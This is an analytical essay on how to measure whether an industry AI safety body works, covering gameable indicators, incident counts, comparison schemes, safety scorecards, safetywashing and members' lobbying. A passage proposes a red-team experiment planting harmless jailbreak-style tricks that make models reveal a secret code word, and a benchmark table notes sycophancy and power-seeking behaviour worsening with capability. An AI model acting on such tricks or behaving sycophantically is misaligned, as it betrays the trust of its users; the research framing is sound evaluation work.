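| Indicator | What it shows | How to game it | Who could collect it without exposing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing: time from discovery to warning | Whether warnings arrive while they are still useful | Start the clock late, or send a quick warning too vague to use | An auditor who reads the dates in companies' bug records and publishes only medians |
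| Sharing: share of warnings acted on | Whether recipients find the warnings useful | Count opening a message as action | The body's staff, with an auditor checking a sample |
| Sharing: time to fix | Whether warnings lead to safer models | Block one wording of an attack and leave close variants working | A government institute that retests the models |
| Sharing: share of relevant developers reached | How much of the problem the channel can cover | Define "relevant" as "member" | The same institute, by testing which models have the flaw |
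| Standards: adoption | Whether members accept the standard on paper | Copy its wording into a policy | Anyone, from published policies |
| Standards: conduct when the standard is costly | Whether the standard changes decisions | Weaken the policy just before the decision | An auditor who reads launch records and publishes yearly totals |
| Research: developers' use of the results | Whether funded work reaches practice | Fund work that developers had already planned | Independent researchers, from test reports and interviews |
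| Incidents: near misses per million hours of use | How often safeguards come close to failing | Classify near misses as routine errors | A confidential reporting office outside the companies |
| Incidents: harms, by severity | How much damage occurs | Dispute that the model caused the harm | A public authority that also hears from victims |

Average time to fix is easy to distort, even by accident. Suppose a body warns five companies about a flaw. Four of them fix it, after 2, 4, 9 and 30 days, and the fifth never does. The average for the four is about 11 days. If the slowest had given up instead, the average would fall to 5 days, even though fewer companies had fixed the flaw. The share of companies that fix the flaw within 30 days avoids this problem, because it would fall from 80% to 60%.

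The target for warnings acted on should not be 100%, because a company that tests a jailbreak shared by a rival and finds that its own model resists it has done its job. For each warning, recipients could report whether they changed something, had already fixed the flaw, found that their model didn't have it, or did nothing. To record what they changed, members of the Frontier Model Forum could use the list of nine permitted uses of shared information in their agreement, which, as the Forum describes it, includes improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents.

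Good figures on speed and action can hide poor reach. Suppose a flaw affects ten developers, six of whom are members of the body. The body warns those six within a day, and three fix the flaw. It could truthfully report that it warned every member within a day and that half of them fixed the flaw, but only 30% of the affected developers have done so.

Adoption is the weaker of the two indicators for standards, because a company can adopt a practice that requires no sacrifice. Suppose members release 20 models in a year. In 18 cases, the agreed tests finish on time and the company follows the standard. In the other two, finishing the tests would delay the launch by a month, and both companies launch anyway. The overall compliance rate is 90%, but it is zero for the launches that compliance would have delayed. An auditor could find such cases by looking for launches where, a few weeks before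 the planned date, tests were incomplete or the model had crossed a danger threshold. The auditor should apply the policy that was in force when training began, because otherwise a company could comply by rewriting the policy the week before launch. Publishing totals once a year would keep launch plans from rivals, which matters under antitrust law.

When a developer uses a test that a research fund paid for, that shows the work was useful, but the developer might have paid for it anyway. The fund could check whether its grants made a difference by tracking the applicants it narrowly turned down. If most of them found money elsewhere and developers used their results just as often, the fund added little. A good test may take a year or two to build, so counting how many developers use the work too early would miss useful projects. This measure also undervalues negative results, such as a study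 showing that a popular safeguard doesn't work.

Incidents should be counted relative to how much AI is used. If people use AI agents twice as much next year, the number of near misses could double with no decline in safety, just as more flights would mean more crashes. Companies also need to be able to report near misses to an organization they are not afraid of. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others since 1976. It removes the names and publishes the lessons, and it has no power to fine anyone.

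AI has no equivalent of NASA's system, but California has part of what one would need. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify their claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). An agency with that power could read confidential records and publish only totals. The same report warns that California will still need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

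### More reports, fewer incidents

Even with a trusted collector, the number of reported incidents is an unreliable measure of how many occur. Suppose developers have 40 incidents in a year and report 25% of them, which makes 10 reports. The next year, a safety body persuades them to be more open and their safeguards improve, so they have 30 incidents and report 60% of them, which makes 18 reports. Reports have risen by 80% even though incidents have fallen by 25%.

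The arithmetic is simple, because the number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the reporting rate:

- incidents: 30/40 = 0.75 times the first year's figure
- reporting rate: 60/25 = 2.4 times
- reports: 0.75 × 2.4 = 1.8 times

A newspaper that had only the incident reports would conclude that AI accidents had nearly doubled. A body that made its members more secretive would get better coverage. If 60 incidents occurred and developers reported 10% of them, there would be only 6 reports, and the industry would appear safer than ever.

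To correct for this, someone has to estimate the reporting rate from a second source. Suppose outside researchers find 12 incidents in the first year without help from developers, and developers had reported 3 of them. That suggests a reporting rate of 25%, so the 10 reports imply about 40 incidents. In the second year, the researchers find 10 incidents, of which developers had reported 6. That suggests a rate of 60%, so the 18 reports imply about 30 incidents.

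The method relies on researchers being equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents. But conspicuous incidents are easier to find and harder for companies to keep quiet, so the estimated reporting rate will probably be too high and the estimated total too low. The small number of incidents is a bigger problem. If developers had reported 4 of the 12 incidents in the first year instead of 3, the estimate for that year would be 30, and there would be no estimated improvement.

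It is safer to interpret reports of serious public harm and reports of near misses differently. Companies can rarely hide serious public harm, so a rise in those reports probably reflects a real increase in incidents. More near-miss reports in a body's first few years are mostly a sign of openness, and receiving none is more worrying than receiving fifty.

### Two schemes that publish their counts

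The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database that its members use to recognise terrorist images and videos. When a platform finds such material, it computes a hash, a code that identifies the file but can't be turned back into it. Other members compare new uploads with the hashes. If an upload matches, they review it and decide under their own rules whether to remove it. The database resembles a channel for AI warnings in that competitors alert each other to a threat without sharing the dangerous material.

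According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025. The number of hashes had grown by about 123,500 in a year, but GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) gave the same figure of 408,000 items. Most of the new hashes were therefore probably copies or edited versions of material already in the database, unless members had removed about as many items as they added. This repetition makes the number of hashes a poor guide to the number of threats, though it can help catch videos that people have altered to evade detection. For example, the database has 119,764 hashes for one killing in Udaipur, India, and three for a shooting in Louisville, Kentucky.

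To judge whether the database works, outsiders would need to know how often an upload matched a hash, how often the platform then removed it, and how quickly. Neither total shows this, and GIFCT's account of the database has no such figures. Members have given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, nearly always to agree with them, and agreement on such a small share is weak evidence that the rest are accurate. A working group reviewed the database with a terrorism research consortium and recommended ways to make it more transparent and accurate. GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry out the recommendations during 2025.

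Membership totals are also a weak measure of reach. GIFCT grew to 39 members in 2025, but it names only 23 companies and services that are connected to the database or in the process of connecting. It gained seven members that year and lost X, one of its founders, for a net gain of six. Losing a very large social network could easily matter more than gaining several small ones.

GIFCT also counts how often it activates its emergency procedure after an attack, which it did 14 times in 2025. The 2024 report gave seven activations for 2024, but the 2025 report lists only five for that year, so the increase was either 100% or 180%. GIFCT had also revised the procedure in September 2025, and six of the 14 activations belonged to a new, more flexible category. An AI body that changed its definition of an incident partway through a year would have the same trouble showing a trend.

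The second scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), passes technical signs of cyberattacks between the US government, companies and others. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, created it in 2016. A 2015 law requires the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to review the sharing every two years. The table gives figures from the inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

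| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Most of the jump in 2024 came from one cybersecurity company that had joined in March. That company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the total probably counts the same indicators twice. Without this company, the total would have risen from 1.1 million to about 1.5 million. Similarly, the collapse in 2022 happened because one federal participant had stopped contributing.

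A cost measure would be just as misleading. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. At that price, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to a little over $1 in 2024, even though the main change was that CISA had gained one prolific contributor. The number of participants was still 65% below its peak, and the inspector general blamed the decline partly on the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, as The Record reported in 2024.

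Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. When the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) reviewed 2019 and 2020, participation had grown but the quality of the information had barely improved. The information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. CISA officials later said that participants had more trouble finding indicators relevant to their industry than dealing with the number of indicators. For the latest review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten. The participants interviewed found AIS useful and effective, but people who value a service are more likely to answer questions about it.

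Even official reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same period. The volume shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, but according to MeriTalk, a joint report by several agencies' inspectors general concluded that sharing had improved in 2021 and 2022. Both findings may be correct, because the joint report covered more than AIS, but anyone who read only one would get the wrong impression.

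AIS has performed worse than GIFCT on paper, but outsiders know more about what is wrong with it because an inspector general could read the agency's records, interview its staff and publish what it found. It reported that one company, which it did not name, supplied most of the data. An AI body could appoint an auditor with similar access. That auditor should publish the share of warnings that comes from the largest contributor, because an exchange that depends on one company may stop working if that company loses interest.

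### What the scorecards measure

Other researchers have scored AI companies on what they disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that signed a set of eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

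The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the study's standard for having an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

Companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. The difference is due to Palantir's score. The average is 17% if Palantir gets zero and 23% if it gets full marks, as it does in the detailed table. With 16 companies, one company's score can noticeably change a finding about the whole industry.

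The study measures disclosure better than it measures conduct. A score of 0 means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score 0. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although only eight of the 16 made models that produce them. The commitments were also vague, and the two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores. Two people guessing would agree about half the time, so many of the judgements were debatable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and sensibly recommend writing more precise commitments and requiring companies to report on them.

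The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because the companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Counting the frameworks measures adoption. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades their quality, along with much else. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The table combines the index's latest grades, from July 2026, with the list of original Seoul signatories.

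| Company | Signed at Seoul | Forum member | Grade for safety framework | Overall score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | Yes (as Google) | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes (as Zhipu) | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | No | D | 0.65 |
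| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

A list of signatories to the Seoul commitments is a poor measure of adoption. Z.ai had no published framework two years after signing, and got the same grade as Alibaba, which had not signed. Mistral, another signatory, did no better than DeepSeek, a non-signatory. Nine companies are too few to estimate the effect of the commitments.

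The Index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Pausing alone is the most expensive thing a framework can require. A count of published frameworks would not have shown the change, since all four companies still had one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

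To produce the grades, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. Their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts behind a C+ broadly agreed or gave very different grades.

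Some of the indicators favour companies that cooperate with the institute or share its views. One gives credit for engaging with its survey, and another for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. The five companies that answered the survey also rank in the top five. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer questions, or because the answers gave reviewers evidence that they lacked for the other four.

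The latest edition added indicators for military use and for how companies handle major safety incidents, so a drop in a company's grade may partly reflect the new indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Because the Index covers matters outside the Forum's mandate, such as privacy and watermarking, the grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are the most relevant for judging the Forum. The "information sharing" grade is less relevant than it sounds, because it mostly concerns what companies tell the public and governments, while the Forum's channel carries private warnings between companies.

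### How to find out what the body caused

Forum members lead both scorecards, which makes the Forum look effective. But given the Forum's admission criteria, selection is a much better explanation for their lead than luck. In the White House study, the six members took the top six places among 16 companies. If membership had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of that would be 1 in 8,008, because there are 8,008 ways to choose six companies from 16.

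The comparison is also slightly circular, because Wang and colleagues awarded one of the 30 indicators largely on the basis of Forum membership. Without that indicator, the gap between members and non-members narrows only from 34 percentage points to 32.

The date of signing causes more trouble when comparing Forum members with other companies. First-round signers of the White House commitments averaged 69%, and second-round signers averaged 45%. The first-round signers were all six Forum members and Inflection, which scored 37%. But Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so Inflection's score doesn't show how OpenAI or Google would have behaved outside the Forum.

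#### Before and after joining

When King and Lenox compared each chemical company with itself over time, too few had joined or left to estimate the effect of membership precisely. The Forum provides even less data, since only two companies have joined since it began. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, and both signed the commitments there. If either company's safety practices improved afterwards, nobody can tell whether joining the Forum or signing the commitments was the cause.

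The founders are no easier to study, because they announced the Forum five days after making their White House commitments, which included a promise to establish or join a body of this kind. Joining the Forum was partly a way of keeping that promise, and any change in the founders' conduct after July 2023 could have come from the commitments rather than the Forum.

#### Tracing a specific practice

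A more promising method is to follow one distinctive practice from the day the body recommends it. The Forum's new scheme for rating cyber jailbreaks would suit this, because a company is unlikely to invent the same scale independently. Researchers could record when each member starts using it and whether members then fix the most serious jailbreaks sooner. They could also track a similar practice that the Forum has not addressed, such as how companies handle another kind of flaw. If both improve equally, the cause is probably something other than the Forum.

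Members help to write the Forum's guidance, so it may describe what they were already doing or about to do. An auditor could check this by comparing the first draft with members' internal procedures at the time. It is harder to correct for the small number of members. If three of six members adopted the scheme, each of them might improve more than every non-adopter. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even this perfect result would occur by chance one time in 20 if the scheme had no effect.

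#### A planted weakness

An experiment could avoid some of these problems. An independent tester, with permission from the heads of the six companies, would proceed as follows:

1. Find 40 harmless weaknesses that work on all six companies' models, such as tricks that make a model reveal a meaningless code word it should keep secret.
2. Sort them into 20 pairs of similar difficulty.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and report the winner to one randomly chosen member as if an ordinary researcher had found it.
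4. Keep the other weakness in the pair secret.
5. Retest every model daily for 30 days, recording when each weakness stops working, and then disclose everything.

The secret weaknesses provide the baseline, since companies fix some flaws without any warning. Suppose that after 30 days the reported weaknesses still work on 30% of the other five members' models, and the secret ones on 70%. Reporting to one member would then have led to fixes in 40% of the cases at other companies, and the daily tests would show how fast the warning had spread. Testing the weaknesses on models from companies outside the Forum would show whether those companies benefited too.

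This is the best of the four methods because the tester reports weaknesses chosen at random, whereas companies choose for themselves whether to join the Forum. But a fix for one weakness may also block its partner, which would hide some of the benefit. Staff may learn to recognise the tests and respond faster than they would to a real warning. A harmless trick might turn out to work for dangerous requests too, and the tester would then have to disclose it immediately. The experiment also covers only information sharing. It can't test whether a company would delay a profitable launch in the face of a catastrophe, because nobody can stage one.

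#### Few members, many new rules

The experiment is also weaker because the Forum has only six members. Using forty weaknesses makes the estimate for these six companies more precise, but it is little help in predicting how a seventh would behave. One very slow company could account for most of the failures, and readers might be able to identify it even from anonymous results. The Forum could enlarge the sample by admitting more companies, but if it admitted every developer, it would have no non-members to compare them with, as happened with nuclear operators.

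New laws and government programmes introduced at the same time affect all four methods. The Index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Of these companies, only xAI is not a Forum member, which suggests that the deadlines influenced companies independently of the Forum.

Even when the weakness is planted, the warning about it could spread through a government channel. The US Treasury's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, brings companies and government agencies together to find and patch software vulnerabilities quickly. If the first company warned both Gold Eagle and the Forum, the tester would see the other companies fix the flaw but wouldn't know which channel the warning came through. The tester would need to ask each company how it learned of the flaw, or see the Forum's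 records.

The legal protection for sharing is also unstable. The 2015 law, which shields companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The current extension runs only to 11 December 2026, though the House has passed a bill that would renew the law until 2035, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. If the law lapsed and Forum members shared less, the Forum would look worse for a reason outside its control.

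If the Forum recorded the date of every warning, researchers could use these interruptions to check whether sharing fell when the protection lapsed and recovered when it returned. That would help separate the law's effect from the Forum's. The Forum would need to start with the dates it already has, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them from memory years later.

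## How can one tell real coordination from reputational cover?

Measuring a safety body's effects would take years of dated records, but legislators and customers have to decide sooner how far to trust its members. For now they mostly see memberships, publications and promises, which would be much the same whether the body makes its members safer or only makes them look safer.

A body can provide cover in several ways. The simplest is through membership itself, which a company can mention to a customer or a senator, who assumes that somebody checked the company's safety practices. Publications can also substitute for changes in practice, because a report on good testing takes a few months of staff time, while following it may delay a launch. Members can also write down what they already do and call it a standard. If six companies spend 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 8 weeks on safety tests before each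 release, all of them already meet a two-week minimum, whereas a four-week minimum would make two of them test for longer. Finally, a visible effort at self-regulation can persuade legislators that they don't need to act.

A safety body can provide reputational cover without anyone acting in bad faith. The researchers who write its guidance may sincerely believe it while their employers' lobbyists use it to argue against a bill. So asking whether members are sincere is less useful than looking for events that would be likely if the body worked and unlikely if it didn't.

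### Two kinds of decoupling

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate and then carry on much as before. Researchers call this decoupling, usually meaning a gap between policy and practice. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell argue that this definition hides a more common and more serious gap between means and ends. In these cases an organisation does what it promised, but the practice doesn't achieve its purpose.

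A company's frontier safety framework might require it to finish testing for biological risks before it releases a model. If the launch team releases the model with half the tests undone, the company has broken its own policy. But the company could also run every test and follow the policy without making the public any safer, if the tests are multiple-choice questions that don't predict whether a novice could make a virus in a laboratory.

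Bromley and Powell link the second gap to growing pressure on organisations to be transparent and to do what their policies require. When nobody knows whether a practice works, they expect monitoring it to complicate the organisation's internal structure, keep the organisation constantly reforming itself, and divert resources from its main goals. An AI company might add review committees, rewrite its framework every year, and have its safety researchers spend more time documenting tests than improving them. But a company that was learning quickly might also rewrite its framework every year, so these symptoms are only a reason to look closer.

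An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework will miss cases where following it doesn't reduce risk, as the chemical industry's certifiers may have done. To find such cases, the auditor has to check whether the framework's tests measure the risk they are meant to measure, for example by comparing models' scores on virology questions with how much the same models help novices work with harmless organisms in a supervised laboratory.

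Some organisations do more than their policies require. Desai studied community policing at law enforcement agencies across a country in *Decoupling in a Different Way* (2026). Agencies that practised it more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker among agencies facing competing pressures. Desai's explanation is that a written policy raises expectations and makes the practice harder to drop later. An AI company may likewise use a safeguard it has never promised, and a scorecard based on published documents would miss it.

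### Safetywashing

Greenwashing is making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" for when people and companies misleadingly present their work as helping to make AI safe. Scholl also noted that greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, even if the hotel mainly wants to save on its water bill. Similarly, an AI safety body could be partly a public relations exercise and still reduce risk.

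Safetywashing is harder to prove than greenwashing. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but there is no agreement on the right approach to AI safety.

Developers often report progress on safety benchmarks, but a model may score higher simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to test for this in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then gave each model a capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale on which the models differ most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings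 are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 77.7% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when a question lacks the facts to answer it | −37.3% |
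| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks were largely measuring capability. The formula a benchmark uses can matter as much as its topic. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and another only 20.1%.

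A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect whatever the reason. But a company would have made the same progress by training a larger model with no safety work. Improvement on sycophancy would be more impressive, since the more capable models did worse on it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones, but a safety body could easily repeat the calculation. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability for each new safety benchmark, and a body could require this for every benchmark it endorses.

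### Why joining reveals so little

How much membership should reassure an outsider depends on how many careless companies would also join. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is careful, and that 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones would join a certain body. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a company is careful once it has joined:

P(careful | joins) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

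Joining raises the outsider's belief that the company is careful by only four percentage points. Passing an audit would raise it much more if 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones would pass.

| What the outsider learns | Careful companies | Careless companies | Belief that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| It joins | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| It stays out | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| It passes the audit | 90% | 30% | 75% |
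| It fails the audit | 10% | 70% | 13% |

With these invented figures, a company's refusal to join is far more informative than its decision to join. The Frontier Model Forum's admission criteria may keep out more of the careless companies than the example assumes. If so, membership would be stronger evidence that a company is careful, but it wouldn't show that the Forum had made it careful.

An audit is also less informative if the company controls which results outsiders see. Suppose a company that fails can hire a second auditor, whose verdict is independent of the first, and publish only a pass. Then 99% of careful companies and 51% of careless ones can show a pass, so seeing one raises the probability that a company is careful to 66% instead of 75%. With three attempts, that probability is 60%. Publishing every result would fix this, as would letting someone other than the company choose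 the auditor.

Paying a high membership fee doesn't necessarily show that a company is careful. A $1 million fee is the same for careful and careless companies, so it mostly separates rich companies from poor ones. Opening test records to an inspector is more informative, because it takes a careful company some staff time but may expose a careless one.

Careful companies sometimes have reasons to avoid strong signals too. Maxwell argues in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a company that does a lot voluntarily may reveal that it can comply cheaply, and that if a law follows, the regulator may enforce it more strictly against that company. An AI developer that says little about its safeguards may therefore be careless, or it may be careful and wary of regulators.

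### Doing just enough to avert a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how companies can use voluntary action to avoid government regulation. In the first stage of their three-stage model, companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. In the second, the public sees this cut and decides whether a campaign for a stricter law is worth the cost of organising it. If the public campaigns, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. In the third, the companies produce and sell their goods. Companies that want to avoid a law make the smallest voluntary cut that leaves the public with too little to gain from a campaign.

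Some invented numbers show how this could work for AI. Suppose a campaign would win a law that gives the public 60 units of safety, but would cost the public the equivalent of 20, for a net gain of 40. If companies had already provided V units voluntarily, the campaign would start from a stronger position and win a total of 60 + 0.2V. The public will not campaign if V is at least 60 + 0.2V − 20, which means V must be at least 50. The companies therefore offer 50. This is less than the 60 the law would have required, but the public is better off because it gets 50 without a campaign instead of a net 40 with one.

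Maxwell and colleagues' main finding on welfare is that, under certain conditions, self-regulation that averts a law leaves both the companies and the public better off than a political fight would have. They conclude that antitrust authorities should sometimes let companies coordinate their voluntary cuts. They don't claim that the result is ideal. In their model, the averted law would itself have been weaker than the best possible one, because the public is large and hard to organise.

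The finding depends on how voluntary action affects the public's bargaining position. If the companies' efforts made legislators less willing to listen, so that a campaign would win only 60 − 0.25V, the companies could prevent the law by offering 32. The public would then be worse off than if the companies had offered nothing.

The model also assumes that voluntary action is visible and binding. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep it, but an AI company can rewrite its safety framework at any time. Four leading developers have already weakened or dropped pledges to pause. If the companies in the example cut their effort from 50 to 35 after legislators had moved on, the public would have lost by not campaigning. Thomas Lyon, one of the paper's three authors, argues in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that the public can still campaign later, with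 the resources it has saved. That is less reassuring for AI, because a catastrophe may happen first. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later economic model, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

There is some evidence that companies respond to the threat of law. Maxwell and colleagues examined 17 toxic chemicals whose release the US government did not regulate, and found that total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after the researchers adjusted for income, population and the possibility that pollution affects membership. But membership is only a rough proxy for the threat of law, and local campaigners may also have embarrassed companies directly.

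Whether self-regulation weakens demand for a law is a separate question. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They described voluntary programmes that varied in how many companies joined and how much they did, and asked participants whether they still wanted strict regulation. Modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company had joined.

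In the researchers' simulations of the resulting political contests, supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases without self-regulation (Malhotra 2019). This fell to 4% if all companies joined a demanding programme and to 16% if they all joined an undemanding one. In one example, the demanding programme meant making plastic containers with 70% recycled material, and the undemanding one meant 30%. The companies got most of the political benefit by all taking part, even if the programme was undemanding.

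An AI safety body with more members can spread warnings and standards further, but it may also be better at averting a law, even if it requires little of its members. The Forum has only six members, so it should be less able to avert a law than a body that every developer had joined. However, these experiments concerned the environment, and people may react differently to AI. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes two studies in which corporate action sometimes increased support for a law, depending on people's politics.

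### The Forum doesn't lobby, but its members do

The Frontier Model Forum says that it "does not engage in lobbying". Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported the same position when the Forum began, and listed lobbying spending by its members and future members. Anthropic, which first registered to lobby in 2023, spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

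The larger members spend much more. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives 2025 totals of $26.3 million for Meta, $17.9 million for Amazon, $13.1 million for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and $9.4 million for Microsoft. In the second quarter of 2026, these four spent $16.6 million, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million that quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI spent about $1.2 million, judging by the difference between the half-year total in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and the first-quarter figure in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Together, the Forum's six members spent nearly $20 million on lobbying in those three months.

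Much of this lobbying had nothing to do with AI safety, since the big technology companies also lobby on taxes, trade and other issues. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a lobbying filing doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a measure, or whether it got its way. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered AI safety standards, among other subjects, but it could have been trying to strengthen or weaken them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support, but the filings alone can't show whether she is right.

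They do show that the members pursue goals that would help the Forum. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on frameworks for safety oversight and on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Even if the Forum's statement is true, it reveals little about the Forum's political role, because the members have their own lobbyists. To find out whether members use the Forum to resist laws, one would have to check whether they argue in letters and testimony that a bill is unnecessary because the Forum exists.

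Campaign spending shows some people's aims more clearly. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that generally opposes AI regulation, had raised over $100 million from donors including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The fund began a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a bill that would make AI companies publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. Meta set up two funds to support candidates friendly to the industry. Brockman's donation was not OpenAI's, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the industry's leaders would welcome binding versions of their own promises.

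Other members have asked for government involvement. According to Wallstreetcn's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up AI Safety Organisation* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, the three companies first sought a regulatory framework with the US government. The White House drafted an order, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, and officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. In that case self-regulation followed the failure of a government plan and did not cause it. The same article quotes a person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that new organisations solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes create them just to answer public concern. The Forum may serve as cover for only some of its members.

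### The case for weak commitments

Defenders of voluntary bodies can accept most of this and still value them, partly because a public promise gives critics something to use against the company that made it. Outsiders would not have noticed developers weakening their pledges to pause if the developers had not published them. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, including about safety, and a company that has made promises has more to explain than one that has made none. Infobae reports that the FTC has already demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy policies.

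This works best for precise promises, such as "We will finish these five tests before release." A promise to "take appropriate precautions" is hard to check. Companies may also promise less if they expect critics to hold them to their word, as Desai's account of unwritten practices would suggest. Critics who want more commitments should therefore treat a company that broke a published promise no more harshly than one that refused to make any.

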